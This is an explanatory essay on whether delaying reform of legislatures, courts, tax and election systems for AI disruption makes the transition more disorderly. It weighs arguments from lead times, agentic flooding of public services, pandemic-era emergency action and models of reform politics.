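# Preparing democratic institutions for AI disruption: does delay make the transition more disorderly?

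## What does preparing democratic institutions for AI mean, and why is the timing disputed?

Preparing democratic institutions for artificial intelligence (AI) means changing them so that they keep working while AI alters the economy, security and politics. Institutions here are the lasting bodies and rules through which a democracy governs itself, such as legislatures, courts, election systems, tax agencies and constitutions. The dispute is mainly about when to change them. One side wants reform before the disruption arrives because it expects later reform to be rushed and disorderly. The other side expects early reform to lock in mistakes and thinks governments learn what to do by waiting.

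People also differ on how much disruption to expect, though the question of when to prepare arises either way. Some expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Others expect the strains already on courts, tax offices and job-seekers to grow.

### Four layers of reform

Reforms range from a new form at a benefits office to a new constitution, and timing that suits the first may be bad for the second. The properties that matter most for timing are a reform's lead time, meaning the time from starting it to having it work in practice, and how hard it is to undo.

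| Layer | Examples | Usual lead time | Difficulty of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional change | Voting rights, emergency powers, the rules for referendums | Years, sometimes decades | High: usually takes another amendment |
| Statute | A law on AI developers, a new tax base | Months to several years, then time to implement | Moderate: a majority can repeal it, but people and firms have adapted to it |
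| Agency capacity | Technical staff, data systems, testing laboratories | One to several years | Low on paper, though a lost team takes years to rebuild |
| Procedures and plans | Rules for sorting requests, contingency plans | Weeks to months | Low: the agency can usually rewrite them itself |

These ranges are rough and vary by country. An amendment to the US constitution normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The states took 202 years to ratify the Twenty-seventh Amendment, on congressional pay, but only 100 days in 1971 to ratify the Twenty-sixth, which lowered the voting age to 18 and had passed the House of Representatives by 401 votes to 19. Britain has no single constitutional document, and Parliament can change most constitutional arrangements by ordinary statute.

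Most US states can amend their constitutions by popular vote. In November 2026, voters in Missouri and Montana added a fundamental right to direct democracy to theirs, as Sabino (2026) reported in *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States*. The measures had nothing to do with AI, but they show how the constitutional layer works. Voters secured the right to put laws on the ballot in the same year that observers began to worry about how AI affects that right.

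By contrast, agencies can change a procedure almost at once. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), from the British civic-technology charity mySociety, gives two examples. Britain's information regulator now considers public benefit when deciding which freedom-of-information complaints to take first. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, scores applications and then chooses partly at random among those above a cut-off, which saves applicants and assessors the work that a finer ranking would require.

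Agency capacity takes years to build but can be cut in a single budget, so it doesn't fit a simple scale from slow and permanent to quick and reversible. The usual fear about acting early, that a country will get stuck with its first attempt, therefore applies much more to constitutions and statutes than to a team of engineers in a ministry. This literature uses "governing capacity" to mean whatever lets a government decide and act well, which includes legal powers and procedures as well as agency capacity.

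### The disruptions at issue

When people think of AI disruption, most think of work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, November 2026) reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would have predicted, about 31.9 million against 33.4 million. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, the two research groups that produced the figure, found that the gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. A narrower finding points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the wider economy hardly changed.

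A lasting fall in paid work would also reduce US federal revenue, most of which comes from income and payroll taxes, while more people needed help. This is still an inference, because the jobs figures do not measure revenue.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, reported in February 2026 that criminals and state-linked attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. It also says that, regardless of attackers' skill, one fault can cause failures in several sectors at once, because a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education.

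AI can strain public services by increasing the number or complexity of the requests they receive. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) call this "agentic flooding" in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, and their August 2026 dataset lists 84 likely cases in 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts, for instance, attribute much of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims that people wrote with AI. In July 2026, Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* that the US tax authorities were receiving an overwhelming number of comments on draft regulations, many of them machine-written. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* describes how supporters of a go-kart track used AI to help them send a local council 3,682 submissions about a lease. The submissions totalled some 345,000 words, which the track operator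 estimated would take staff 45 days to read.

It is hard to say how much of this AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues started with 2,288 candidate services and kept only the 84 where an official or a reputable outside source blamed AI for the surge. Officials did so in 58 of them. This shows that the complaint is widespread, but the researchers do not claim to show that AI caused the surges. Their finding about remedies is more relevant to timing. Governments can impose fees and limits on requests much faster than they can add staff or redesign a service, but these measures also keep out people with good claims. The researchers therefore advise governments to check now which services are exposed, build digital identity into the most exposed ones, and determine which protective measures the law allows.

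*Drowning in slop*, an essay by the British policy writer Freedman (2026), gives the underlying reason. Many legal and regulatory processes rest on the assumption that only a few of the people entitled to use them will do so, and the effort involved kept the numbers down. Once that effort disappears, the same rules produce different results. Political scientists use the term "institutional drift" for cases like this, where changing circumstances alter the effects of an unchanged rule.

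Ballot initiatives are open to the same drift. They let citizens put a proposed law to a popular vote if they collect enough signatures, and the number required made sense when collecting them was slow and expensive. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (January 2026), the political scientist David Altman describes political groups using AI to draft initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. But George and Klaus (2026) note in *AI and Democracy*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI did not cause the widespread damage people had feared in the many elections of 2024, though they think worse is possible.

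The last disruption is concentration of power. George and Klaus observed in January 2026 that AI in the United States is largely in private hands, which puts immense power in a few Silicon Valley firms. AI companies are still subject to tort, contract and criminal law, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so Diez (2026) overstated the problem that September in *Frontier Politics* by writing that the leading AI laboratories act "almost like states" and are free from democratic oversight. But Bengio and colleagues also give stronger evidence for the concern. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they sell, and only the companies know much of what went into them, so a legislature that wants to regulate these systems depends on the companies for information.

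### How to recognise a disorderly transition

A transition is disorderly when institutions change in response to these disruptions through abrupt, improvised or unlawful steps, or amid unrest, instead of through procedures known in advance. A country could lose a great many jobs and still rewrite its tax code in an orderly way, though that wouldn't guarantee the new code was a good one.

Abruptness is the easiest sign of disorder to measure. One can count the days between a measure's announcement and its taking effect, and check whether the people it binds had any warning. But speed alone does not make a change disorderly. The Twenty-sixth Amendment was adopted very quickly, yet every step followed a procedure that had been in the Constitution since the eighteenth century.

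Action outside ordinary procedure is a better guide. It includes emergency decrees, bills advanced without their usual hearings, and agencies using old powers for purposes the drafters never considered. Such action may be legal. George and Klaus recall that in 2024 a Romanian court annulled the first round of a presidential election after a Russian operation had reportedly used AI and other digital tools to influence the result, and the country had to vote again. Courts may have the power to do this, but it is outside the ordinary procedure for choosing a president.

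The statute book and the official gazette show when a government repeatedly reverses itself, for example by imposing a rule, suspending it, then bringing back a version of it a few months later. Such reversals are a bad sign when they follow political pressure and leave people unable to plan, but governments should still correct mistakes.

Unrest, meaning riots, political violence and strikes that stop public services, is the most visible sign of disorder and the hardest to interpret, because it nearly always has several causes. It can also follow from a process that breaks no rules. Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system finds a popular grievance, drafts a legally sound initiative for mass deportation, and collects the signatures in days. The measure passes with 58 percent of the vote, and a constitutional crisis and violent street protests follow. This imagined case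 is not evidence of how likely such events are, but it shows that a test of legality alone would miss some disorder.

Testing whether delay makes a transition more disorderly would mean comparing countries or periods that faced a similar shock, some with reforms already in place and some without, because a single bad episode cannot settle the question.

### From cultural lag to the evidence dilemma

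The worry is about a century old. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in technology and the adjustment of laws and customs to it. Industrial accidents were one of his main examples. Machinery was injuring American workers in large numbers by about 1870, but states didn't begin to replace the old law, which required injured workers to sue their employers, until around 1910. Identifying this lag doesn't establish whether anyone in 1870 could have written a good compensation law.

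In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler also argued that change had begun to outrun people's capacity to adapt. He called for "anticipatory democracy", in which citizens would meet in assemblies to debate the long-term future of their communities while they could still influence it. He wanted to make foresight a regular part of democratic life instead of leaving it to planners.

The British scholar David Collingridge was much less confident about foresight. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what others later called the Collingridge dilemma. A society can control a young technology easily and at little expense, but does not yet know what it will do. By the time the effects are clear, industries, habits and jobs have developed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the motor car, whose most serious problem, according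 to a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, was the dust it raised from untarred roads. He concluded that, because prediction fails, decision-makers should prefer choices that they can correct later at low cost.

Lawyers have since concentrated on the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and others brought the phrase into wide use around 2011. Bengio and colleagues don't use the phrase, but they describe the same problem in AI, where the best systems improve markedly from month to month while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. For example, some existing rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer,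 so a threshold based on training may miss some of the models its drafters meant to cover.

People often cite the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma together, but the two have different implications. The pacing problem alone would call for starting sooner or legislating faster. Under the Collingridge dilemma, starting sooner also means starting with less knowledge.

Bengio and colleagues bring the two together in what they call the "evidence dilemma". Although AI changes quickly, evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. This dilemma resembles Collingridge's, except that he stresses that waiting makes control harder, whereas they stress the harm that happens during the wait. They add that time alone may not produce the missing evidence, because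 tests before release predict real-world behaviour poorly and companies keep much of what they know to themselves. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to call for or introduce measures that generate evidence sooner, such as safety evaluations, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The report makes no policy recommendations, and it concerns the risks of AI systems rather than the design of constitutions, so applying its dilemma to courts or electoral law goes beyond what it covers.

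### The positions

Advocates of early action want governments to begin the reforms that take a long time now, including constitutional ones, so that tested institutions are in place when the disruption comes. Diez takes this view and wants institutional innovation at the centre of democratic thinking. Several contributors to the Journal of Democracy's *Safeguarding Democracy for the AI Era* also favour acting early. Danielle Allen and Glen Weyl argue that avoiding the collapse or capture of democratic control will take new ways of governing, and Aviv Ovadya calls for reinventing democratic infrastructure.

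People who favor waiting want governments to use existing law and delay large reforms until the effects of AI are clearer, so that new rules address problems that have already appeared.

A middle position treats the layers separately. Its supporters would build governing capacity now and postpone most substantive rules, meaning rules on what people and firms must or must not do. The other two camps can accept parts of this, because a person can favor acting early on one layer and waiting on another. A legislator might want a contingency plan for a failed election this year, a technical agency by the next budget, and no constitutional amendment until the country has seen much more of what AI does.

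## Why might delay make the transition more disorderly?

Advocates of early reform often put their argument in a sentence. ARI, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, holds that adjusting policies now "is easier than scrambling after the fact". Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will disrupt work, security or politics so much that some institutions will have to change.
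2. Those changes have long lead times, often several years.
3. If governments start late, the disruption will probably arrive before the changes work.
4. Governments will then have to make rules in a hurry, with overloaded staff and a frightened or angry public.
5. Institutions cannot speed up enough under that pressure without skipping the procedures that keep change orderly.

The conclusion is that the later governments start, the more disorderly the transition is likely to be.

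The premises about lead time and lateness show only that a country may have to face the disruption without the reform for a while. Whether disorder follows depends on what the government does in the meantime, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions cannot speed up. That is also its weakest claim, because many governments moved much faster than usual in 2020.

### Long lead times

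The European Union took over three years to pass its AI Act, while the technology kept advancing. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, treats this as a sign that processes lasting years cannot keep up with systems that change in months. Slow lawmaking is a reason to start early, but CFG also worries that the Act came too early and may commit Europe to rules that don't fit how AI develops. It expects the Act to be hard to amend.

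Faster drafting would not remove every delay. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and they doubt that even very advanced AI would shorten this much. People need time to learn a subject before they can decide well about it. Politicians serve terms of several years, and replacing a leader can take months or longer, so when the disruption comes, most of the people in charge will be those whom voters and boards had already chosen.

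Reforms take time to work, so disruption can arrive before they protect institutions. Suppose a reform takes four years to start working, and disruption is equally likely to arrive in two, four, six or eight years. The gap is the number of years institutions face disruption before the reform starts to work.

| Reform starts | Reform works from | Gap if disruption comes in year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Expected gap |
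|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 years |
| In 2 years | Year 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 years |
| In 4 years | Year 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 years |

If the reform starts in year *s* and takes *L* years, and the disruption arrives in year *T*, the gap is *s* + *L* − *T*, or zero if that number is negative. The expected gap is the average over the possible values of *T*.

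Each further delay also adds more to the expected gap. Starting in year 2 instead of now moves the finish from year 4 to year 6. The chance that the disruption has already come during those two years is one in two, so the delay adds one year to the expected gap. Waiting another two years moves the finish to year 8. The chance is then three in four, so the second delay adds a year and a half. A government that does nothing until the disruption arrives has a gap of four years in every case.

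These numbers measure exposure, not disorder. A country might get by for three years without a new tax base by borrowing and relying on existing laws, while another might finish its reform on time and still have riots. The example also assumes that a reform begun today would be as good as one begun four years later, which people who favour waiting deny.

### The same change in less time

A gap of a few years matters more when technology is advancing quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They reason that the world's research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI's share rivals the human share, total research effort should grow much faster.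 This is a forecast, and slow experiments would hold some fields back.

To show what such a pace would mean for governments, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into one decade. In that decade, thirty newly independent states write their constitutions in a single year, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

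MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the trouble comes from uneven speed. Technical change accelerates, but people still need the same time to talk, learn and reach agreement, and many institutions keep fixed calendars. If everything sped up equally, the same history would just happen faster. They compare the mismatch to living through the past century's technical change at its actual pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A parliament would face many more consequential decisions per sitting day.

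*Too late, too sudden* (2016), by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, describes a similar problem in climate policy. In its "soft landing" scenario, governments start cutting emissions early, and firms replace old equipment as it wears out. In its "hard landing" scenario, politicians put off the short-term costs and then impose abrupt limits. Energy becomes scarce and expensive, and assets tied to fossil fuels suddenly lose value.

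Delay can make the climate transition more disorderly because there is a carbon budget, the total greenhouse gas the atmosphere can hold before warming passes a chosen limit. Every year of high emissions uses up some of the budget, so a later start requires steeper cuts. Steep cuts are especially disruptive because power stations can run for 30 to 40 years.

In *The near-term impacts of climate policies and climate change* (2025), the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, compares an early, gradual climate transition with one that starts three years late and then happens suddenly. In 2030, world GDP is 0.4% below the baseline in the gradual case and 1.3% below it in the late one. When policy shifts in 2027 in the late case, world GDP falls by 1.2% and the unemployment rate rises by 1.3 percentage points.

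The NGFS (2024) long-term scenarios also include a "Delayed Transition", in which yearly emissions do not fall until 2030 and governments then need strong policies to keep warming below 2°C. The NGFS concludes that the adjustment grows disproportionately with delay.

The damage estimates in the long-term set are now in doubt. In December 2025, researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) withdrew a paper on the economic cost of warming (PIK, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). The NGFS (2025) acknowledged the same day that it had used the paper's method for its damage estimates. The retraction weakens those estimates, but it doesn't change the arithmetic that requires later cuts to be steeper.

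The climate models are still poor evidence that delay causes political disorder. The NGFS says its scenarios are not forecasts. It classes a scenario as "disorderly" when governments delay their policies or diverge from one another, so delay counts as disorder by definition. The published results cover output, jobs, prices and energy, but not emergency decrees or riots.

The parallel with AI also fails at its most important point. Climate negotiators have agreed on a temperature limit, and scientists can estimate the emissions budget that goes with it, so a country that starts late knows it faces the same task in less time. AI policy has no agreed limit on job losses or the concentration of power, and a year of waiting does not use up a measurable allowance. A government that waits might find it has more to do, or that half of its planned reforms were unnecessary. The comparison holds better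 for things that are slow to replace. Like power stations, trained staff and working data systems take a long time to produce, however urgent the need.

### Leaving the problem to later AI

If AI becomes capable enough to compress a century of progress into a decade, perhaps it could also do the catching up. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this reply seriously. It is usually made about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If superintelligence escapes human control, other preparations will not have mattered. If it does what people want, they can ask it to solve the remaining problems. On this view, only the control problem is worth preparing for.

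They accept the reply for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand today is of little use beyond the short period before that happens. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that shapes people's preferences, because both will probably come late.

They argue that other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a government or a company. Nobody could then use a later, stronger system to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. AI might also damage public debate before anyone can use AI to repair it.

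MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue against waiting because early precedents can last. Governments are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones countries build later. They expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. They add that rivals may find it easier to agree to share power before knowing who will have it. But a bad rule could last just as long as a good one. The argument from precedent therefore supports early action only where someone will set the precedent anyway, as with autonomous weapons, and a government can choose only whether to take part.

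For a democracy's courts, tax offices and election systems, the time lags matter most. Advanced AI could draft a new tax code in an afternoon, but legislators would still have to understand it, bargain over it and persuade voters to accept it. Officials would also need permission to use the AI. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, American and British civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. Procurement and privacy rules might stop officials from using AI just when they needed it, so even a plan to rely on later AI requires some administrative reform beforehand.

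### Rules made under load

The online repository arXiv offers a small example of how an overloaded institution makes rules. Scientists use it to share papers before journals have reviewed them, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month, starting that day.

Boboris (2026) explained the decision on arXiv's behalf in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how many papers a person could produce, and moderators only had to restrain the few who went well beyond it. Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. Boboris called the cap a stopgap to give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools and decide what to expect of authors who use AI.

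The cap treats a careful researcher with three good papers the same as someone who submits machine-written filler. Avasthi (2026), who opposes it, notes that rejected papers count towards the total, and objects that the time volunteers can spare now determines how much science enters the record. The academic blogger telescoper (2026) observed that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to its other authors, so large collaborations can easily avoid it by taking turns, but someone who works alone cannot.

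This case is mild by the signs of disorder described earlier. The change was abrupt, since submitters had no notice, but arXiv acted within its powers, gave its reasons and can lift the cap whenever it likes. Avasthi recalls that arXiv had already responded to the problem a year earlier, when it began to require peer review for review articles and position papers, mostly out of concern about AI-generated text. The better moderation tools take longer to build and were not ready. This fits what Schmitz and colleagues found in government services, where officials can impose limits much faster than they can add staff.

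It is impossible to tell from one case whether earlier investment would have made the cap unnecessary. A similar cap would have more serious consequences in a public office. A scientist who reaches the limit can post the paper next month or on another site, but a benefits office would turn away people with a legal right to help.

### A political climate that the disruption makes worse

Overload makes it harder to write good rules even when people are calm, and Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that they will not be. He assumes that some years will pass between the widespread use of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. In those years, governments will have to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence and, if so, who may build it and under what conditions. They will have to make these decisions after human-level AI has disrupted their politics.

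Leicht expects the damage to come partly from job losses. AI agents could replace many white-collar workers at once, including young, wealthy and politically active people in every region. Voters might then demand either a crackdown on the technology or more social spending than the state can sustain. He compares this with the mid-nineteenth century, when industrial upheaval made balanced policy very hard.

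Relations between countries could also get worse. A country without access to the best AI might fall behind economically, or it might attack a rival first because it feared the rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage. Legislators, who already struggle to understand new technology, would face so many alarming events that they could not tell which mattered most.

Leicht warns against drafting laws on superintelligence now, even though politics is calmer than it will be later. He argues that too little is known about what such systems will be like, what risks they will pose and what governments will then be able to do, so much of this work is "bound to miss the point". He adds that earlier proposals of this kind were easy to misinterpret and mostly proved inapplicable. He also expects proposals on the necessary scale to have no political chance until human-level AI is in wide use,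 when the disruption will make politicians willing to act but also cloud their judgement.

Leicht would instead protect the conditions for making good decisions later. He wants researchers to study AI's effects on jobs and to involve parties and unions before the subject becomes partisan, because a sensible measure proposed first may prevent a worse one. He also favours wider international access to advanced AI, so that fewer countries feel threatened, and more expertise inside government.

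This differs from the advice of MacAskill and Moorhouse, who would begin designing institutions now for distant matters such as the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space. Leicht also sets aside a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse build their case on one. Very fast progress may leave little time for job losses to sour politics before the important decisions, while slower progress would leave time for that but also give institutions more time to adapt. The strength of the two arguments therefore can't simply be added together.

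Leicht supports his claim with historical analogies but does not test it. He also does not establish how much a shock damages policymaking, since a frightening event can unite politicians as well as divide them.

### Can institutions speed up when they have to?

The argument for acting early is much weaker if governments under pressure can do in months what normally takes them years. Suppose the government in the invented example waits for the disruption and then completes the four-year reform in one year. Its gap is one year whenever the disruption comes, which is only half a year longer than the expected gap from starting now. The government would also know what it was preparing for.

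The COVID-19 pandemic was a recent large-scale test of this. In March 2020 the United States enacted a relief package of about $2.2 trillion, 16 days after the World Health Organization described the outbreak as a pandemic. The Senate passed it 96 to 0, and the first payments reached bank accounts about two weeks after it became law. Britain announced on 20 March that it would pay most of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, and it opened the scheme to claims a month later. In December, US regulators authorised a vaccine, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The mumps vaccine, previously the usual example of fast development, took about four years.

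Democratic institutions acted quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, but mostly by using systems and powers they already had. Since 2013, the British tax authority had collected payroll data each time employers paid their staff, so it could check claims for wage support against those records. It had no such records for people who had recently become self-employed, and the government at first left many of them out. Germany had subsidised shorter working hours in earlier recessions and only had to loosen the conditions. The American vaccine reached the public through an emergency power that Congress had created in the early 2000s.

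Governments that lacked the capacity used blunter rules. Members of Congress wanted to replace the wages of people who lost their jobs, but many states ran unemployment benefits on computer systems too old to calculate a separate supplement for each person. Congress therefore gave every recipient the same extra $600 a week. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that more than two-thirds of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work. The money did arrive, which mattered more to many families than whether the amount matched their lost wages.

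Elections are a closer parallel to the democratic institutions at issue here. Washington State, which already voted by post, held its presidential primary on 10 March 2020, while it was at the centre of the first large American Covid-19 outbreak. Wisconsin relied mainly on polling stations. The day before its April election, the governor ordered a postponement, the state's supreme court overruled him, and the US Supreme Court decided which late postal ballots would count. Milwaukee opened five polling places instead of about 180. The comparison suggests that preparation helped, but it may not explain the whole difference, because Washington voted before the strictest lockdowns and Wisconsin's parties were already fighting over election rules.

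By November, however, many states had made postal voting easier, and about 43% of American voters used it, a large change in seven months. Texas then asked the Supreme Court to set aside the results in four other states, partly because officials there had altered the rules during the pandemic. The court refused to hear the case. The losing side might have disputed the result under any rules, but it could cite the late changes as a reason.

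MacAskill and Moorhouse use the vaccine as an example of slowness. A key advisory meeting came almost a month after the company announced its trial results, and they suggest that a requirement for at least 15 days' public notice may have been one reason. That requirement could explain only about half of the wait, and regulators also had to examine the data. Public notice also helps keep change orderly, so a government that abolished it to save time would give up some of what early reformers want to protect.

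The pandemic was easier to handle than AI disruption might be in at least one respect. Most of the emergency measures were temporary and paid for with borrowed money, so legislators did not have to agree on who would permanently lose. A new tax base or a constitutional amendment requires that agreement, and nothing in 2020 shows that governments can reach it in weeks. AI may help officials draft rules and process claims faster than in 2020, but it cannot make up for records that nobody collected or powers that no legislature granted. The experience of 2020 therefore supports acting early on data, staff and standby legal powers much more than on detailed rules for AI itself.

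## Does reform become harder to agree on once AI has shifted power?

Permanent reforms need agreement on who will bear the losses. Advocates of acting early think this agreement is easier to reach now, while nobody knows whom AI will favour. Once some firms, officials or countries have gained power from AI, they will have less reason to accept limits on it. This argument applies however fast a government works, since a parliament that could pass any law in a week would still need the votes.

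Economists and political scientists have studied the claim that reform becomes harder to agree on once power has shifted, but mostly in settings unrelated to AI. Their work supports the claim for rules that protect nearly everyone from a disaster, such as one group seizing the state, but supports it much less for reforms that move money between groups, such as a new tax base.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

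In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan separate the choice of rules from the choices people later make under them. The more general and lasting a rule is, the harder it is for people to tell which version would serve them best, so they are more likely to agree on one they could accept from any position. Brennan and Buchanan call this a veil of uncertainty. For example, a vote on one road has obvious winners and losers, but a vote on how a legislature should decide about all roads for the next fifty years has few, because every voter will sometimes want a road and sometimes have to pay for someone else's.

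They were adapting the "veil of ignorance" of the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know who they were. Real legislators know who they are, and Vermeule (2001) explains in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* that a constitution can usually only leave them unsure which side a decision will benefit. Writers on AI use Rawls's phrase for this weaker condition, in which parties settle the rules before knowing whom the rules will favour.

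In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the United States and China. Each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. They argue that both should accept because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of it. The two sides would need to agree before either has won, because the winner would have no reason to share.

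A sure 20% share and a 20% chance of everything give the same share on average, so the argument depends on each extra slice being worth less than the one before. If, for example, value rises with the square root of the share and the whole is worth 1, a sure 20% is worth 0.45 and a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20. A country would then take the sure share until it thought its chance of winning was above 45%. The opportunity for a deal could therefore close well before the race ended, as soon as one side believed it was far enough ahead. A leader who cares mainly about beating the rival might never want the deal.

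MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument about power within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will do more to protect their chance of gaining it, and restrictions on them may come too late.

### When uncertainty blocks reform

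Uncertainty can also defeat a reform that most people would have ended up liking, as Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed. Take 100 voters. Forty know that a reform will gain them 0.2 each. Of the other sixty, twenty will gain 0.2 and forty will lose 0.2, but none of them knows which. Each of the sixty therefore expects

(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) ÷ 60 ≈ −0.07

and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although sixty people would have gained from it and the total gains would have exceeded the losses by 4. Nobody in the example is irrational or afraid of risk, and everyone knows the overall numbers.

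This result seems to contradict Brennan and Buchanan's prediction because only some of the voters are uncertain about their own prospects. If none of the 100 voters knew anything about their prospects, each would expect the average gain of 0.04 and vote yes.

| What voters know | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who will gain | 100 | 0 | Passes |
| Forty know they will gain, and sixty are unsure | 40 | 60 | Fails |
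| Everyone knows | 60 | 40 | Passes |

The reform fails only when some people know how it will affect them and others don't. If the forty winners already know they will gain, everyone else has a lower chance of gaining. AI policy is probably closer to this case than to one in which nobody knows. A company that owns data centres can already guess which tax rules would suit it, while an accountant may have no idea whether AI will raise her income or end her career.

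Support for a reform also depends on whether it removes a risk people already face or creates a new one. A rule that stops anyone from using AI to seize the government is like insurance, and people who dislike risk will support it even if they think a seizure is unlikely. Moving taxation from wages to capital might help most households, but it creates a risk for each of them by replacing an arrangement they know with one they don't. Fernandez and Rodrik note that, if people dislike risk, a large reform can strengthen their preference for the status quo. The veil should therefore help most with limits on power, provided that no strong group already expects to escape them, and least with reforms that redistribute income.

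A rejected reform also tends to stay rejected, because voters don't learn how they would have fared under it and may never discover that rejecting it was a mistake. Fernandez and Rodrik compare this with a reform that passes by mistake. In their example, ten voters know they will gain 0.3. Among the other ninety, twenty will gain 0.3 and seventy will lose 0.067, but nobody knows who will be in which group. Each of the ninety therefore expects to gain about 0.015, and everyone votes yes. Seventy people then discover that they have lost, and they can repeal the reform at the next vote.

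AI may weaken this advantage of the status quo. In the model, people learn who gains from a reform only by trying it. But AI will change jobs whether or not a legislature acts, and a translator who loses her work learns that she would benefit from a fund for displaced workers. If the twenty hidden winners in the first example learned that they would gain, the reform would pass. Waiting could therefore make reforms like this one easier to agree on.

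Adopting a reform early can also build support for keeping it. In a 2004 comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, the economist Antonio Ciccone argued that a reform encourages people to move into the activities it rewards, and that they then vote to keep it. Something like this happened after Taiwan and South Korea opened to trade in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Businesses that had opposed the change later became its firmest defenders. But authoritarian governments imposed those reforms, so these cases offer little guidance on how to win the first vote in a democracy.

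A democracy could try to win the missing votes by compensating the losers. If each of the sixty winners in the first example paid about 0.13, the forty losers would be no worse off, and every voter would expect to gain. After the reform, though, the winners would be a majority and could cancel the payments, so voters who foresaw this would not believe the offer.

### Concessions from rulers who need their citizens

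A well-known explanation of how democracy spread also depends on promises that nobody believes. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that wealthy elites in nineteenth-century Europe feared revolution, so they gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. On this account, handing over money would not have removed the danger, because the elites could stop the payments once the unrest ended. The vote gave poorer people lasting control over taxes.

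Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worker's income is 50 when the elite shares nothing and 75 when it shares as much as it can. A successful revolt would give the worker 65, because fighting destroys part of the country's wealth. The elite shares only in years when a revolt is possible. If that is one year in five, the worker's income averages about 55, which is worse than revolting. Only giving workers the vote, which brings 75 every year, will prevent a revolt. If revolt is possible four years in five, sharing in those years raises the average to 70, which is better than revolting, and the elite can keep its monopoly on power.

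So a constant threat may lead to fewer rights than an occasional one. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without giving voters real power, while Britain and France extended the vote. They accept that changing values, rivalry within elites and middle-class pressure also helped extend the vote, especially to women. Their main evidence is the unrest that came before reforms such as Britain's 1832 Reform Act.

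If automated policing reduced what the worker could expect from a revolt to 45, revolt would be worse than accepting 50, and the elite would have no reason to offer anything. AI could make late reform harder in this way because, on this theory, rulers share power when people they need or fear demand it, not because times are calm.

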